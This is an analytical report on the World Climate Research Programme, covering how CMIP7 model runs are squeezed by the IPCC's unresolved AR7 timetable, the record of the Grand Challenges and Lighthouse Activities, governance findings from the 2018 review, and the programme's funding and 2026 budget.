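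The shortage of time also affected how scientists dealt with the hot models. Scientists could not identify which CMIP6 models warmed too much until the output was available. The three studies that the IPCC used to correct its temperature projections then had to pass peer review by January 2021. All three did, but Hausfather and his colleagues did not publish their advice for other users of the archive until 2022.

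### The Assessment Fast Track

CMIP's organisers designed the Assessment Fast Track, the small set of optional experiments for the next report, partly to avoid another rush. A task team proposed a list in September 2023. According to CMIP, the team consulted modelling centres and the wider community twice before the coupled modelling group endorsed the final selection in March 2024. The experiments also serve scientists who feed global model results into regional models or into studies of crops, rivers and ice sheets.

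CMIP7's Assessment Fast Track was originally called the "AR7 Fast Track". CMIP (2025) said it changed the name because many national and regional assessments also use the projections. The new name was also convenient because nobody knew when AR7 would be due.

The CMIP International Project Office's *Fast Track v2 survey analysis* (2024) found that 27 of 28 modelling groups planned to contribute to the Fast Track, on the understanding that they would deliver data by the end of 2026. Eighteen intended to use a newer model than in CMIP6, six planned to use both old and new versions, and three had only a CMIP6-class model. In the earlier *Fast Track v1 survey analysis*, some respondents had warned that if the timetable made them run their CMIP6 model again, the results would hardly differ.

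Further problems with the forcing data then took up much of the spring, according to the CMIP International Project Office's *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026). In February someone noticed a jump between the ozone data for the pre-industrial control run and the data for the historical simulation. The correction raised ozone in the historical data by about 10%. CMIP's leaders asked centres that rely on this dataset to repeat their 172-year historical simulations if possible. Four days later, the office reversed its advice on which ozone data to use for the control run.

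Centres did not have all the data they needed for the high and very low emission scenarios until 14 April. That day, they learned that one version of the emissions files had set all emissions from burning vegetation to zero, so any centre that had used those figures had to start again. The new data archive, due to open on 11 May, opened in early June.

Impact modellers felt the delay most because they can start only when the global models have finished. Katja Frieler, who coordinates a large comparison of impact models, told the modelling centres in April that her group had "not yet given up the hope" of contributing to AR7. She asked for their historical simulations immediately so that her colleagues could prepare while waiting for the projections. According to the CGIAR Climate Data Hub's *What's next*, CMIP7 results were still arriving slowly in the archive in mid-2026, and most would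 follow in the second half of the year.

The IPCC scheduled the expert review of Working Group I's first draft for 10 August to 2 October (IPCC, 2026), so the authors must have written it almost entirely without CMIP7 output. In the previous cycle, the equivalent review began nearly a year after the first CMIP6 output appeared. The time for analysis also looks short. In AR6, the literature cut-off came about six months before government approval. If the gap is the same in AR7 and approval comes in May 2028, the cut-off would fall around November 2027, about 17 months after the CMIP7 archive opened.

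Peer review will take up much of those months. In April 2026, CMIP's leaders told the WCRP's Joint Scientific Committee that researchers feared journals were too slow for the AR7 deadlines. WCRP reports that the committee agreed to work with the CMIP leaders on a public statement. The committee can do little more because it has no authority over journals. Much faster review would also have a drawback, because the IPCC relies on journals to catch mistakes before its authors see a paper.

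### How closely research follows the cycle

CMIP's history is the best evidence that the IPCC's calendar affects what scientists do. Its organisers timed CMIP3 for the 2007 report, and four of the seven figures in that report's summary for policymakers used CMIP results. The IPCC's deadlines put researchers under heavy pressure during CMIP5. Many modellers therefore wanted to separate CMIP6 from the IPCC, and the organisers took the scenarios out of the compulsory experiments, partly because projections combine so many assumptions that they reveal little about how the climate works.

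Modelling centres rushed to meet the AR6 deadline, although nobody had required them to run the scenarios. Dunne and colleagues attribute the rush partly to the centres' own eagerness. The prospect of appearing in an IPCC report was apparently enough to motivate them without a WCRP rule.

Researchers who write emission scenarios follow the IPCC calendar too. To be eligible for Working Group III's first draft, they had to submit their work by 29 September 2026, according to Scenario Compass' *Contribution to IPCC AR7*. Later submissions can be considered only for the second draft in 2027.

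Changes in which experiments modelling centres run, and when, are stronger evidence of the IPCC's influence than a surge of papers just before a cut-off, since authors may only be hurrying to finish work they would have published anyway. But that evidence comes from global modelling and shouldn't be extended to climate science as a whole. For example, the ships that resurvey the WOCE lines about once a decade follow their own schedule.

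### What the deadline is worth

A shared deadline leads dozens of centres to finish comparable simulations at roughly the same time, although no one can order them to. The WCRP could not achieve this by itself. A centre that is three years late misses the report and much of the attention that comes with it. The deadline probably also helps centres get funding, because a government that will have to approve the IPCC's report has some reason to want its national model in it. The size of this effect is hard to estimate, since most of these governments would pay for a climate model anyway.

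O'Rourke found that dissatisfaction with CMIP6's experimental design centred on the IPCC's timetable and the pressure to meet AR6 deadlines, but respondents still wanted CMIP7 to stay aligned with the IPCC in some form.

IPCC deadlines put strain mainly on the people who run and check the simulations. When forcing data arrive late, centres have less time to test them before starting runs that take months, and they may have to repeat those runs if someone finds an error. Respondents to the survey suggested allowing three years to prepare the forcing data. A longer schedule would have given people more chance to find mistakes in the CMIP7 files before the centres began their runs, though it would not have prevented every mistake.

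Centres also have less time for questions the IPCC does not ask, such as why a particular cloud formula fails. Governments understandably want to know how warm it will be in 2100 under different policies, and answering that takes only a few of CMIP's experiments. The old arrangement was hard to justify mainly because centres had to do so much other research to the same deadlines. A short, optional list of experiments for the IPCC is a better compromise, provided that centres actually feel free to leave the rest until later.

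### When governments cannot agree on a date

AR7 formally began in July 2023. Six months later, governments agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029 but could not agree on dates for the three main reports. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, explains that the argument is about the second global stocktake, a review of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at the COP33 climate summit in late 2028. Some countries want all three reports finished in time for the stocktake, while others want at least one to come later.

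The loudest voices for a later date have been India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa. They say that developing countries need more time to review the drafts. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty" and said that people there needed the science to save lives. The meeting was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, though it did reduce the choice to four options, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

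| Option | Working Group I | Working Group II | Working Group III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The practical objections deserve an answer, even though Russia and Saudi Arabia export a lot of oil and gas, which invites suspicion about their motives. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, the panel acknowledged the "very high workload" of the previous cycle when it planned AR7. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* reports that some governments also doubted the schedule left enough time to fill gaps in the research. The late start of CMIP7 makes that concern more credible.

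The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts review the evidence, is due to end in June 2028. Even under the fastest options, only Working Group I would report before then. The other two reports could still influence the political negotiations at COP33 if governments approved them in time, but a report approved in 2029 could only inform the next stocktake, five years later.

The four options differ by only a month for the Working Group I report, which depends most on CMIP. But governments have to agree on the whole timetable together, so their disagreement over the other two reports means this one has no date either. CMIP has said it cannot set a definitive timetable for the Fast Track until the IPCC approves one for Working Group I, and is using a provisional schedule for now. The IPCC's *AR7 Climate Change* lists the third and fourth meetings of Working Group I's authors as still to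 be confirmed.

A later deadline would suit many modellers if they could be sure of it. Without a firm date, a modelling centre has to decide whether to rush out results from an old model or wait for a better one that may miss the report. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, said in April that the uncertainty was making work harder for authors, who volunteer hundreds of hours. Berwyn (2026) reported in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit* that a group of authors raised the timetable and the IPCC's finances in an open letter in November.

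The IPCC runs on about $9 million a year in voluntary contributions from governments. Its trust fund had shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, partly because the United States stopped paying, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. Skea said in April that he had no "existential angst" about this. But the budget became part of the timetable dispute because some countries objected to spending plans that seemed to favour one set of dates. Without an agreed budget for 2027, the secretariat could not have paid for author meetings, even with money it already had.

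Governments met online in the first week of December and approved a partial budget. By then Skea was calling the situation "existential", and he described the deal as a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the outcome. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten African countries had been able to take part, after more than 30 had warned about unreliable electricity and internet connections. The IPCC announced that work on all its planned AR7 reports could continue. Robert Vautard, co-chair of Working Group I, called that announcement "misleading" because conditions would be very difficult, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

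Governments again postponed their decision on the timetable, until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said they would need to decide by the end of 2026 to publish all three reports in 2028, so by his estimate they will miss that date.

### Detaching routine projections from the cycle

CMIP has already made specialised research less dependent on IPCC deadlines. Between its sixth and seventh phases it set up CMIP6Plus, which CMIP (2023) describes as a way for comparison projects to run on a timeline separate from the IPCC's. In CMIP7, projects outside the Fast Track will be able to request model output through a simpler process when they are ready.

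Separating the projections themselves is a bigger step. Several respondents to the CMIP6 survey wanted the basic experiments, the historical simulation and the main scenarios to become a properly funded operational service, which some would have kept in step with the IPCC. If projections were updated regularly, as Stevens and others favour, IPCC authors could use the latest set whatever date governments chose.

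Such a service would also let the historical simulations cover more recent years. The CMIP7 historical simulation stops in 2021 because estimates of more recent air pollution are too uncertain. If governments approve the Working Group I report in 2028, its historical simulations will be about seven years out of date, much as they were in AR6. CMIP held a workshop in October 2024 on how to supply forcing data regularly, but the lack of long-term funding is still an obstacle. Dunne and colleagues credit national research grants with keeping the quality high, but these grants are intermittent and therefore poorly suited to funding a continuous service.

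The deadlock over AR7 strengthens the case for regular updates, which would spare modellers from having to guess when governments will want their results. It also makes funding for those updates harder to find, because centres would have to ask their ministries for it every year without an approaching IPCC report to make the request seem urgent.

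## The Grand Challenges and the Lighthouse Activities

IPCC deadlines carry weight because governments want the reports, but the WCRP's own committee has no such backing when it sets priorities. It has tried to set them twice, first with seven Grand Challenges in the 2010s and then with six Lighthouse Activities under its 2019–2028 strategy. The committee meant both to be temporary and to bring the core projects together, but it has had much more trouble ending them than starting them.

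### The call for clear priorities

According to the IOC, the WCRP's sponsors and a group of national funding agencies commissioned an independent review of the programme in 2008. The panel reported in February 2009. It recognised important achievements but concluded that the programme lacked the focus, planning and funding to meet the challenges of climate change. One of its ten recommendations was to set clear priorities across the whole WCRP, taking account of what the IPCC and other users urgently needed.

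In 2017, Slingo and colleagues looked at what had become of this advice. The programme had done well at involving younger scientists and remained strong in Earth system modelling. As part of its response to the advice on observations, it had set up an advisory council on data, but this may have weakened its links with the Global Climate Observing System. They found no evidence that the sponsors had begun the regular meetings the earlier panel had asked for, and the programme's priorities were still unclear.

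The Grand Challenges were the WCRP's main attempt to supply them. The programme held an Open Science Conference in Denver in October 2011, which drew more than 1,900 people, and asked for ideas there. The Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) then announced six topics. By 2017 it had approved seven, which closely followed the original list:

- Clouds, Circulation and Climate Sensitivity
- Water for the Food Baskets of the World
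- Near-term Climate Prediction
- Carbon Feedbacks in the Climate System
- Regional Sea-Level Change and Coastal Impacts
- Melting Ice and Global Consequences
- Weather and Climate Extremes

A Grand Challenge was supposed to require international cooperation, span several core projects and produce information that decision-makers could act on. It would speed up work on an urgent problem and then close, and the core projects would keep its results.

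The conference gave many scientists a say, but Slingo and colleagues could not establish how the committee decided which challenges took priority. They also heard several definitions of a Grand Challenge. The list covers so much of the climate system that few researchers would have found their own subject missing. That breadth probably made the list easy to agree on, but it also made it a weak guide to priorities.

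### Four questions about clouds

Slingo and colleagues cite Clouds, Circulation and Climate Sensitivity as their example of a challenge that was doing well, which they attribute to strong and energetic leadership. Its leaders were Sandrine Bony, a climate scientist in Paris, and Bjorn Stevens, who has also criticised the way CMIP works. In 2015 they and several colleagues reduced a very large subject to four questions: what controls the storm tracks of the middle latitudes, what controls the rain belts of the tropics, how convection affects cloud feedbacks (the changes in clouds that increase or reduce warming), and what difference it makes when storms cluster together.

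The question about feedbacks led to a field campaign. Small, shallow clouds cover much of the ocean in the trade-wind regions and reflect sunlight. In some climate models, stronger mixing between the moist air near the surface and the drier air above it dries these clouds out as the climate warms. More sunlight then reaches the ocean, which adds to the warming. If the real atmosphere behaves this way, there should be fewer clouds when mixing is stronger.

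The EUREC4A campaign tested this near Barbados in January and February 2020. One aircraft flew in circles about 200 km across and dropped instruments by parachute, which let the scientists calculate how fast the air inside the circle was rising or sinking. Another flew lower and measured the clouds with radar and laser light. In 2022 the researchers reported that stronger mixing did not reduce cloud cover, because the rising air that accompanied it also brought up moisture, which more than made up for the drying.

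This counts against models in which trade-wind clouds thin out greatly, and so against one source of very high climate sensitivity. The evidence comes from one region over about a month, but few WCRP priorities have led so directly from a question to a test. The challenge also produced the workshop that led to the 2020 assessment of climate sensitivity by Sherwood and his co-authors.

The WCRP did not pay for the aircraft. The European Research Council, which funds proposals from individual scientists, provided part of the money, and German, French, British and American institutions also contributed.

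### Water for the food baskets

Slingo and colleagues say that other challenges were struggling to have an impact, without naming them. Water for the Food Baskets of the World had at least two of the weaknesses they describe. It sat mainly within one core project, GEWEX, which had already studied the water cycle for more than 20 years, so it is hard to see what the new label added. It also lacked a small set of questions that one experiment could answer.

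Water for farming was a difficult subject for the WCRP to lead. Whether a farming region has enough water depends on rainfall, but also on dams, irrigation, groundwater and what farmers choose to grow. The programme's scientists mostly study the physical climate. Engineers and crop scientists had much of the other knowledge needed, and they had little reason to look to the WCRP for direction.

Many of the same gaps remain. Stan and Naish (2026) write in *Beyond the Horizon*, a discussion paper on the programme's future, that research still often overlooks groundwater and that current models tend to underestimate extreme rainfall. They also point out that floods and droughts depend partly on how people manage water. The Grand Challenge left nothing comparable to the cloud campaign or the sensitivity assessment, but the remaining gaps do not prove that it failed, because the water cycle is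 hard to observe.

### Did the Grand Challenges steer research?

If funding agencies had adopted the challenges as their own priorities, that would be good evidence of influence, but the 2018 review mentions no funding calls based on one. The panel thought it was hard to see how an agency such as the US National Science Foundation could support a whole Grand Challenge. Such an agency could more easily pay for a particular product of a core project, as NASA did with GEWEX's datasets. The foundation's staff had often attended JSC meetings, but by 2017 they no longer took part in strategic discussions.

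The panel heard that the Grand Challenges may have put funders off by making the programme more complicated. Research budgets were also under pressure, which could also explain the decline in national contributions.

Publications are a poor test of the Grand Challenges' influence because scientists would have written thousands of papers about extreme weather and sea level without the WCRP's list, and it is easy to mention the list in a paper's introduction. The climate sensitivity assessment is better evidence because it brought together specialists from different fields who might not otherwise have worked on the same question.

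The Grand Challenges had a more definite effect inside CMIP6, whose organisers favoured projects that addressed one. A link to a Grand Challenge could therefore help a scientist get simulations from many modelling centres, although the project still needed enough centres willing to run it.

Much of the research was under way before the Grand Challenge. Cloud specialists, for example, had run their own comparison project since the early 2000s, and Bony and Stevens might well have organised their campaign anyway. The Grand Challenge gave cloud specialists a reason to agree on questions with people who studied winds and storm tracks, and a way to attract other researchers.

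Some scientists in the WCRP's core projects regarded the Grand Challenges as a distraction from more fundamental research, while younger researchers found the topics exciting. The core projects had to help supply the expertise for the new activities, but the committee had given little thought to how it would govern them.

### What the 2018 review found

The WCRP's last formal strategy had ended in 2015, and the programme had since used the Grand Challenges as guidance. Slingo and colleagues were very concerned about this. They concluded that without an up-to-date strategy, the WCRP was struggling to set priorities and end less important activities.

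The core projects increasingly set their own agendas, and the JSC did little to make these fit together. SPARC was planning to lead research on atmospheric dynamics, which the panel would have expected CLIVAR to lead. CliC had an activity on the northern and southern oceans that also seemed a more natural fit for CLIVAR. The core projects closed some finished activities, but their panels and working groups had multiplied faster than their funding. The panel thought the projects preferred to continue with their traditional subjects.

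This independence had advantages, since scientists were committed to projects they ran themselves. Slingo and colleagues were impressed by the projects' record but questioned whether a structure more than 20 years old still suited the science.

JSC members said the committee was not working well. Reports from the activities took up most of its meetings. About 70 people attended the 2017 session, and the organisers had to run some of the core project reports in parallel. Members often had to contribute at short notice and felt they had no authority over the agenda. Some rarely came, and others had become reluctant to give up their time because nobody acted on what they said. The panel concluded that low morale was harming the whole programme.

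There was also a dispute about who was in charge. The 1993 agreement makes the JSC responsible for preparing the budget, but the secretariat's director, who stepped down during the review, had indicated that the budget was not a matter for the committee. The panel traced part of the trouble to the agreement, because people disagreed about what it meant for the secretariat to "guide" or "assist" the programme's work. The sponsors could have settled the matter, but their directors rarely met to discuss the WCRP.

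Interviews are quite a good source on these particular questions, although some of the people the panel interviewed may have been airing personal grievances. Members know whether they can influence their own committee, and several of the problems were visible in how it ran its meetings.

### A board, three themes and a new strategy

Slingo and colleagues wanted the sponsors to create a governing board of no more than eight people that would meet at least once a year. It would approve the overall strategy, deal with funding and hold the secretariat's director to account. The JSC's chair and vice-chair would sit on it, and it would eventually have an independent chair. The JSC would still decide scientific priorities, and would have more time for science because the board would handle relations with the sponsors.

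The panel also proposed replacing the four core projects with three permanent "Capability Themes". One would cover natural climate variability and prediction, another Earth system processes, and the third climate change and its feedbacks. A few research projects lasting five to ten years would span the themes, preferably led by mid-career scientists. The panel wanted the new structure in place by 2022.

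The case for the board was stronger than the case for the themes. Nobody was clearly responsible for settling disputes between the JSC, the secretariat and the sponsors, and a board would have filled that gap. The themes would have brought together specialists in the ocean, ice and air, but the panel admitted that the themes overlapped too, since scientists cannot study climate variability separately from climate change. Abolishing the core projects was also risky, because researchers and some funding agencies knew them by name.

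The outcome was mixed. WCRP's *Science and Implementation Plan* (2025) still describes the JSC as the programme's highest-level committee, with no board above it.

| Recommendation in the 2018 review | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A ten-year science strategy | Adopted, for 2019–2028 |
| A five-year implementation plan | First edition dated January 2025 |
| A governing board | Not adopted |
| A new agreement between the sponsors | The WCRP still refers to the 1993 agreement |
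| Fewer than 18 members on the JSC | 16 members |
| Three themes in place of the core projects | Not adopted; the four core projects remain, and there are two new ones |
| A few cross-cutting projects with limited lifetimes | Adopted as the Lighthouse Activities |
| A working group on climate information for regions | Became a full core project, RIfS |
| A working group on developing climate models | A discussion forum, launched in 2026 |

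The WCRP was more willing to add to its structure than to remove parts of it. The main exception was two advisory councils on modelling and data, which the panel thought unnecessary and which are no longer part of the structure. The core projects understandably survived, since each had a large following and the proposed themes had no supporters yet.

### The 2019–2028 plan

The strategic plan has four objectives: to understand the climate system, to predict how it will change over the coming weeks to decades, to work out its response over decades to centuries, and to connect climate science with society. These are sensible aims, but almost any climate research would serve at least one of them. Like the WCRP's two founding questions, they do little to help a committee choose between projects.

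Two new core projects fill gaps that the 2018 panel identified. ESMO brings together the modelling and observation groups, which were previously spread across the programme. RIfS gives regional climate information a permanent place in the programme, after an earlier working group on the subject struggled.

The Lighthouse Activities are where the committee made more specific choices. There are six:

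- **Digital Earths** develops models with details a few kilometres wide, combines them with observations, and tries to include human activities such as city-building.
- **Explaining and Predicting Earth System Change** investigates what has caused recent changes in the climate and uses the results to improve forecasts for the years ahead.
- **The Global Precipitation Experiment** aims to improve measurements and predictions of rain and snow.
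- **My Climate Risk** starts with the decisions that people in a particular place have to make, then looks for the climate information they need.
- **Research on Climate Intervention** studies the removal of carbon dioxide from the air and proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.
- **Safe Landing Climates** asks which severe or irreversible changes people should worry about, and which paths could lead to a safe climate that also meets human needs.

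Some of the Lighthouse Activities have more clearly defined tasks than the Grand Challenges did. The precipitation experiment, for example, has four scientific questions and a planned period of field campaigns. Others are closer to general fields of research.

The new structure took a long time to settle. WCRP (2025) reports that the implementation plan was still awaiting the sponsors' final approval in May 2025, more than six years into the strategy's term. By then the committee was discussing how to prepare the next strategy. Scientists had started work without the plan, but funding agencies had no finished version to consult for most of the decade.

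### What the Lighthouse Activities have done

Safe Landing Climates is closest to delivering something that the IPCC can use. It has led an assessment of tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or an ocean current, may change greatly and often irreversibly. The assessment covers how well scientists understand these changes and their effects on particular regions. In November 2025 the WCRP and the IPCC held a workshop in Paris on tipping points, and the next IPCC report on physical science will have a chapter on them. The assessment's leaders planned to submit their paper to a journal in mid-2026.

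A second assessment covers how much warming each tonne of carbon dioxide causes and how much more warming would follow once emissions stop. In May 2025 its leaders aimed to publish it by September 2026, but by April 2026 they expected only to submit it before the end of the year. The delay leaves less time for peer review before the IPCC's cut-off date.

Steven Sherwood, who led the assessment of climate sensitivity, is a co-chair of Safe Landing Climates. The two new assessments follow a similar approach, in which specialists review all the evidence on a question that many others need answered and finish with a publication. This suits an organisation with little money, since the participants mainly need time, meetings and access to each other's knowledge.

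The other activities are harder to compare. According to WCRP, Digital Earths held a successful international modelling event in 2025 but had made limited progress in coordinating kilometre-scale work with one of the programme's modelling groups, and was still deciding what its research on human systems should cover. Early results from Explaining and Predicting Earth System Change suggest that models, taken at face value, may underestimate future changes. The activity's leaders acknowledged that they would need to do more to achieve their aims in the time available.

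Research on Climate Intervention has had trouble defining its subject. Many organisations want its advice on a controversial topic, and some people believe it gives more attention to reflecting sunlight than to removing carbon dioxide. In 2025 one of its co-chairs suggested that it clarify its scope and perhaps change its name.

The Global Precipitation Experiment has the longest timetable. Its main field campaigns, the Years of Precipitation, are planned for 2028 to 2030, with about three more years to use the measurements. The experiment would therefore run until around 2033, five years after the present strategy ends. A large campaign needs this much preparation, but whoever writes the next strategy will inherit it, whatever their priorities.

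### Why it is hard to close an activity

In May 2025 the JSC decided to survey the Lighthouse Activities about their progress, effects and timetables. Tim Naish, the JSC's chair, stressed that the survey was meant to gather information and was not a formal review. A year later, the committee gave a new task team on scientific priorities the question of what to keep, combine or close.

The decision about Safe Landing Climates is easier. In April 2026 its leaders told the committee that they would welcome ideas for future work but were otherwise open to closing in 2027. They have two assessments to finish, and their completion would be a natural point to end the activity.

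My Climate Risk is a more difficult case. It works through a network of regional hubs (21 in 2025), each of which makes its own scientific plans. According to WCRP, members who discussed the future at a general assembly in 2026 were "quite disappointed at the prospect of sunsetting". Some hubs had only recently joined. The network had also brought in social scientists and researchers from the Global South, whom WCRP has often found hard to reach.

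These are good reasons to preserve the hubs, but not necessarily to keep a separate Lighthouse Activity. One suggestion is to move the hubs into RIfS, which also works on climate information for local decisions. That would reduce duplication, provided RIfS let the hubs continue to choose their own questions. The committee had not decided by the end of the April meeting.

The core projects are wary of scrutiny too. The JSC plans to review each of them every five years, partly with outside experts. At the 2025 meeting Ed Hanna, a co-chair of CliC, called his project's previous review "tricky" and raised concerns about its transparency and whose views it had represented. Xubin Zeng of GEWEX did not want the committee to judge the projects, and Naish agreed that a review should not feel like a courtroom. But a review that everyone finds supportive may be too gentle to recommend closing a project.

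The JSC also gains less from closing an activity than a laboratory director gains from closing a project, because the director can move the staff and equipment to other work. The JSC employs none of the scientists, so it would save some meeting money and secretariat time but could not reassign the volunteers. Some would join another activity, and others would probably leave the WCRP.

### Planning for after 2028

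Stan and Naish, the JSC's vice-chair and chair, wrote their discussion paper to start the debate about a strategy for 2029–2039. They suggest eight research areas:

1. how the parts of the Earth system interact, from local to global scales;
2. the water cycle, floods and droughts;
3. machine learning and artificial intelligence in climate modelling and prediction;
4. the loss of ice, snow and permafrost;
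5. the effects of rising seas on coasts and islands;
6. extreme events and combinations of hazards;
7. the carbon cycle and how to reach net-zero emissions;
8. regional risk and resilience.

Five of these (water, ice, sea level, extremes and carbon) were also subjects of Grand Challenges, partly because no ten-year project could have solved them. The overlap also suggests that asking the community for important topics tends to produce much the same list each time. Artificial intelligence is the newest item. Weather models based on it now match or outperform conventional ones with far less computing power, though they may be less reliable in a climate much warmer than the one they were trained on.

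Stan and Naish describe their list as a starting point and invite others to identify areas of lower priority. They also want the WCRP to treat physical science, data science and benefits to society as "equal pillars". When the committee discussed the paper in April 2026, some participants worried that it left out too much atmospheric science, and others warned against moving too far from fundamental research. The published summary of the discussion does not mention anyone proposing a subject to drop.

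The new task team will assess what the current plans have achieved and report to the JSC's next full session, in 2027. The WCRP ended the Grand Challenges as a group when it moved to a new structure, so the committee did not have to declare that any one of them had failed. The WCRP could end most of the Lighthouse Activities the same way in 2028, the year after the task team reports.

### Whether the second attempt worked better

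The Lighthouse Activities have corrected some of the earlier faults. They belong to a strategy that is still in force, and the implementation plan sets out the purpose of each. Regional climate information now has a permanent structure instead of depending on a temporary project.

The programme is hardly any simpler, however. In 2017 it had four core projects and seven Grand Challenges. It now has six core projects, six Lighthouse Activities and a training academy. GEWEX alone oversees about 40 projects. At the 2025 meeting, participants agreed that some groups duplicated each other's work. For example, Explaining and Predicting Earth System Change and a part of RIfS both study how far climate change is responsible for particular extreme events. The two groups are now developing a common approach, which is useful but requires more coordination.

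The Joint Scientific Committee's meetings still leave limited time for choosing priorities. In April 2026 it heard reports from 15 activities in three three-hour online sessions, which also had to cover the budget, fundraising and the next strategy. Members had two further sessions to themselves. They have not been asked about morale in any later review, so it is unclear whether it has improved.

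The second attempt therefore improved the planning more than the committee's ability to choose. A governing board might have helped with the sponsors, but it would have had the same problem with volunteers it did not employ. The committee could make activities easier to close by agreeing on a final product, such as an assessment or a dataset, when each one starts, and requiring a new proposal from anyone who wants to continue afterwards. Safe Landing Climates has nearly adopted this arrangement, and the people running it are the most willing to end their activity.

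## How the programme is paid for

The Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) has little money of its own to distribute. For 2026 it planned to spend about 564,000 Swiss francs on meetings, travel and other activities across the WCRP, less than a tenth of what the TAO buoys cost each year. National agencies pay for the research and have their own ways of working together.

### The Joint Climate Research Fund

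The 1993 agreement between the sponsors created the Joint Climate Research Fund, an account that the WMO holds and manages. The sponsors normally pay equal amounts into it. The JSC prepares a budget for each two-year period, and the governing bodies of all three sponsors must approve it. If they approve different levels, the lowest applies.

Suppose the committee asks for 900,000 francs, or 300,000 from each sponsor. Two sponsors agree, but the third will pay only 200,000. Because the sponsors must contribute equally, the shared budget falls to 600,000. This rule prevents two sponsors from making a poorer one pay more than it has approved, but it also lets the least willing sponsor set the size of the budget.

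Under the agreement, any sponsor can add money without waiting for the others to match it, and the fund can accept outside grants for activities that fit the sponsors' aims. Unspent money stays in the fund, which is how the programme built up a reserve.

These exceptions soon mattered more than the rule. In June 1994 the programme's director, Pierre Morel, reported on the fund's income to the IOC's executive council. According to his report, *WMO-ICSU-IOC World Climate Research Programme* (Morel, 1994), each sponsor owed $200,000 a year and the WMO was adding more than 2 million francs on its own. The IOC had paid only half of its share in 1993. If the WMO's extra money was also annual, as Morel's wording suggests, the WMO was already supplying about 80% of the fund.

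Slingo and colleagues found that the WMO's share was over 80% in 2017. They describe how the sponsors' contributions, once equal, gradually diverged as the WMO paid more and the other two could not match the increases. Judging by Morel's figures, most of this seems to have happened by the time the sponsors signed the 1993 agreement. The IOC and ICSU later cut their payments as their budgets came under pressure. For 2026 the WCRP expected just 23,000 francs from the IOC.

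The fund has paid the salaries of secretariat staff at the WMO and the costs of meetings of core projects and working groups. It does not pay for ships, computers or research posts. Observers the sponsors send to JSC meetings have to cover their own costs. In 2017 the WMO and IOC found extra money to keep the secretariat running for the second half of the year, and the review panel called the shrinking funding "untenable".

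### Project offices, ships and salaries

Project offices, which host institutions support outside the fund, do much of the programme's administration. WCRP reports that NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) will jointly support the GEWEX office. ESA and the University of Cape Town host a new office for CORDEX, which coordinates regional climate modelling. A research institute in Jülich, Germany, hosts the APARC office.

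Sharing an office between two hosts reduces the risk that one budget cut will close it, much as shared ship time protects the tropical moorings. Tim Naish, the JSC's chair, warned in 2025 that an office could lose its funding at short notice, and a year later a co-chair of CLIVAR said limited funding was affecting staffing.

In-kind contributions are far larger than the fund. Morel counted 700 days of observation by research ships, 125 research flights and 12,000 atmospheric soundings during TOGA COARE. A ship for the TAO array cost $4–5 million a year, and at that rate COARE's ship time alone was worth roughly $8–10 million, several times the fund's annual income.

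Scientists' time is harder to value. Universities and government laboratories pay the salaries of the people who write plans, sit on steering groups and prepare model output, but they rarely record how many hours go to the WCRP.

### How much research the coordination money supports

Slingo and colleagues called the "gearing" of national investment impressive but gave no ratio. The best figures for calculating one are from the mid-1990s, when the fund received about $2 million a year at the exchange rates of the time. IGFA (2000), a report by an international group of funding agencies, puts spending on global change research at $2,114 million in 1995, or about $1,000 for every dollar the fund received.

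This ratio greatly overstates the WCRP's role, because global change research also included work on ecosystems and human societies, much of which other programmes coordinated.

A narrower estimate counts only the WCRP's two big ocean programmes, WOCE and TOGA. WOCE cost around $110 million a year, and the 18 countries in TOGA spent about $46 million a year directly. The total is about 75 times the fund's income. This comparison understates spending on research, because it leaves out GEWEX, climate modelling and most of the satellites, and also understates the cost of coordination, because it omits project offices and volunteers' time.

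A range from 75 to 1,000 is too wide to be much use. American agencies would have paid for much of TOGA anyway, so neither figure shows that the coordination money caused the research, or that another million dollars for the WCRP would bring in $75 million from governments.

If coordination costs a seventy-fifth as much as the research, it has to make that research only about 1.3% more valuable to cover its cost. Even if the offices and volunteers double the cost, the required gain is still below 3%. Common standards for ocean measurements probably added much more value than that, though nobody has measured the benefit.

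### Planning for the worst in 2026

In May 2025 the JSC had to plan the following year's activities without knowing whether its largest grant would survive. WCRP's *Financial Landscape And Opportunities* (2025) sets out two forecasts:

| Income for 2026 (Swiss francs) | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| WMO | 320,000 | 208,000 |
| IOC | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Voluntary contributions from countries | 150,000 | 150,000 |
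| US Global Change Research Program | 457,000 | 0 |
| Total | 950,000 | 381,000 |

The American grant made up almost half of the best-case income. The forecast has no separate line for the third sponsor, the International Science Council, though the WCRP hoped to approach more of its member countries. The spending side also has no line for the secretariat's permanent salaries, so these totals are not comparable with Morel's.

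The WCRP did not expect an answer about the US and WMO money until September or October, which would have been late for organising the next year's meetings. The committee's finance group therefore budgeted for the worst case. It set aside 74,000 francs for running costs, which left 307,000, then added 163,000 from the reserve to make 470,000.

Requests from the programme's activities totalled 1,240,500 francs, of which the group could afford about 38%. Without the reserve it could have afforded only a quarter. The draft allocations below come to 490,000 francs because they include a further 20,000 that the WMO was expected to provide for a modelling group within ESMO.

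| Activity | Requested (francs) | Draft allocation (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| Six core projects | 645,000 | 275,000 |
| Six Lighthouse Activities | 350,500 | 100,000 |
| WCRP Academy, which coordinates training | 135,000 | 15,000 |
| JSC fund for shared priorities | 110,000 | 100,000 |

The JSC's fund included another 55,000 francs for the Academy's office and 20,000 for the tipping points assessment.

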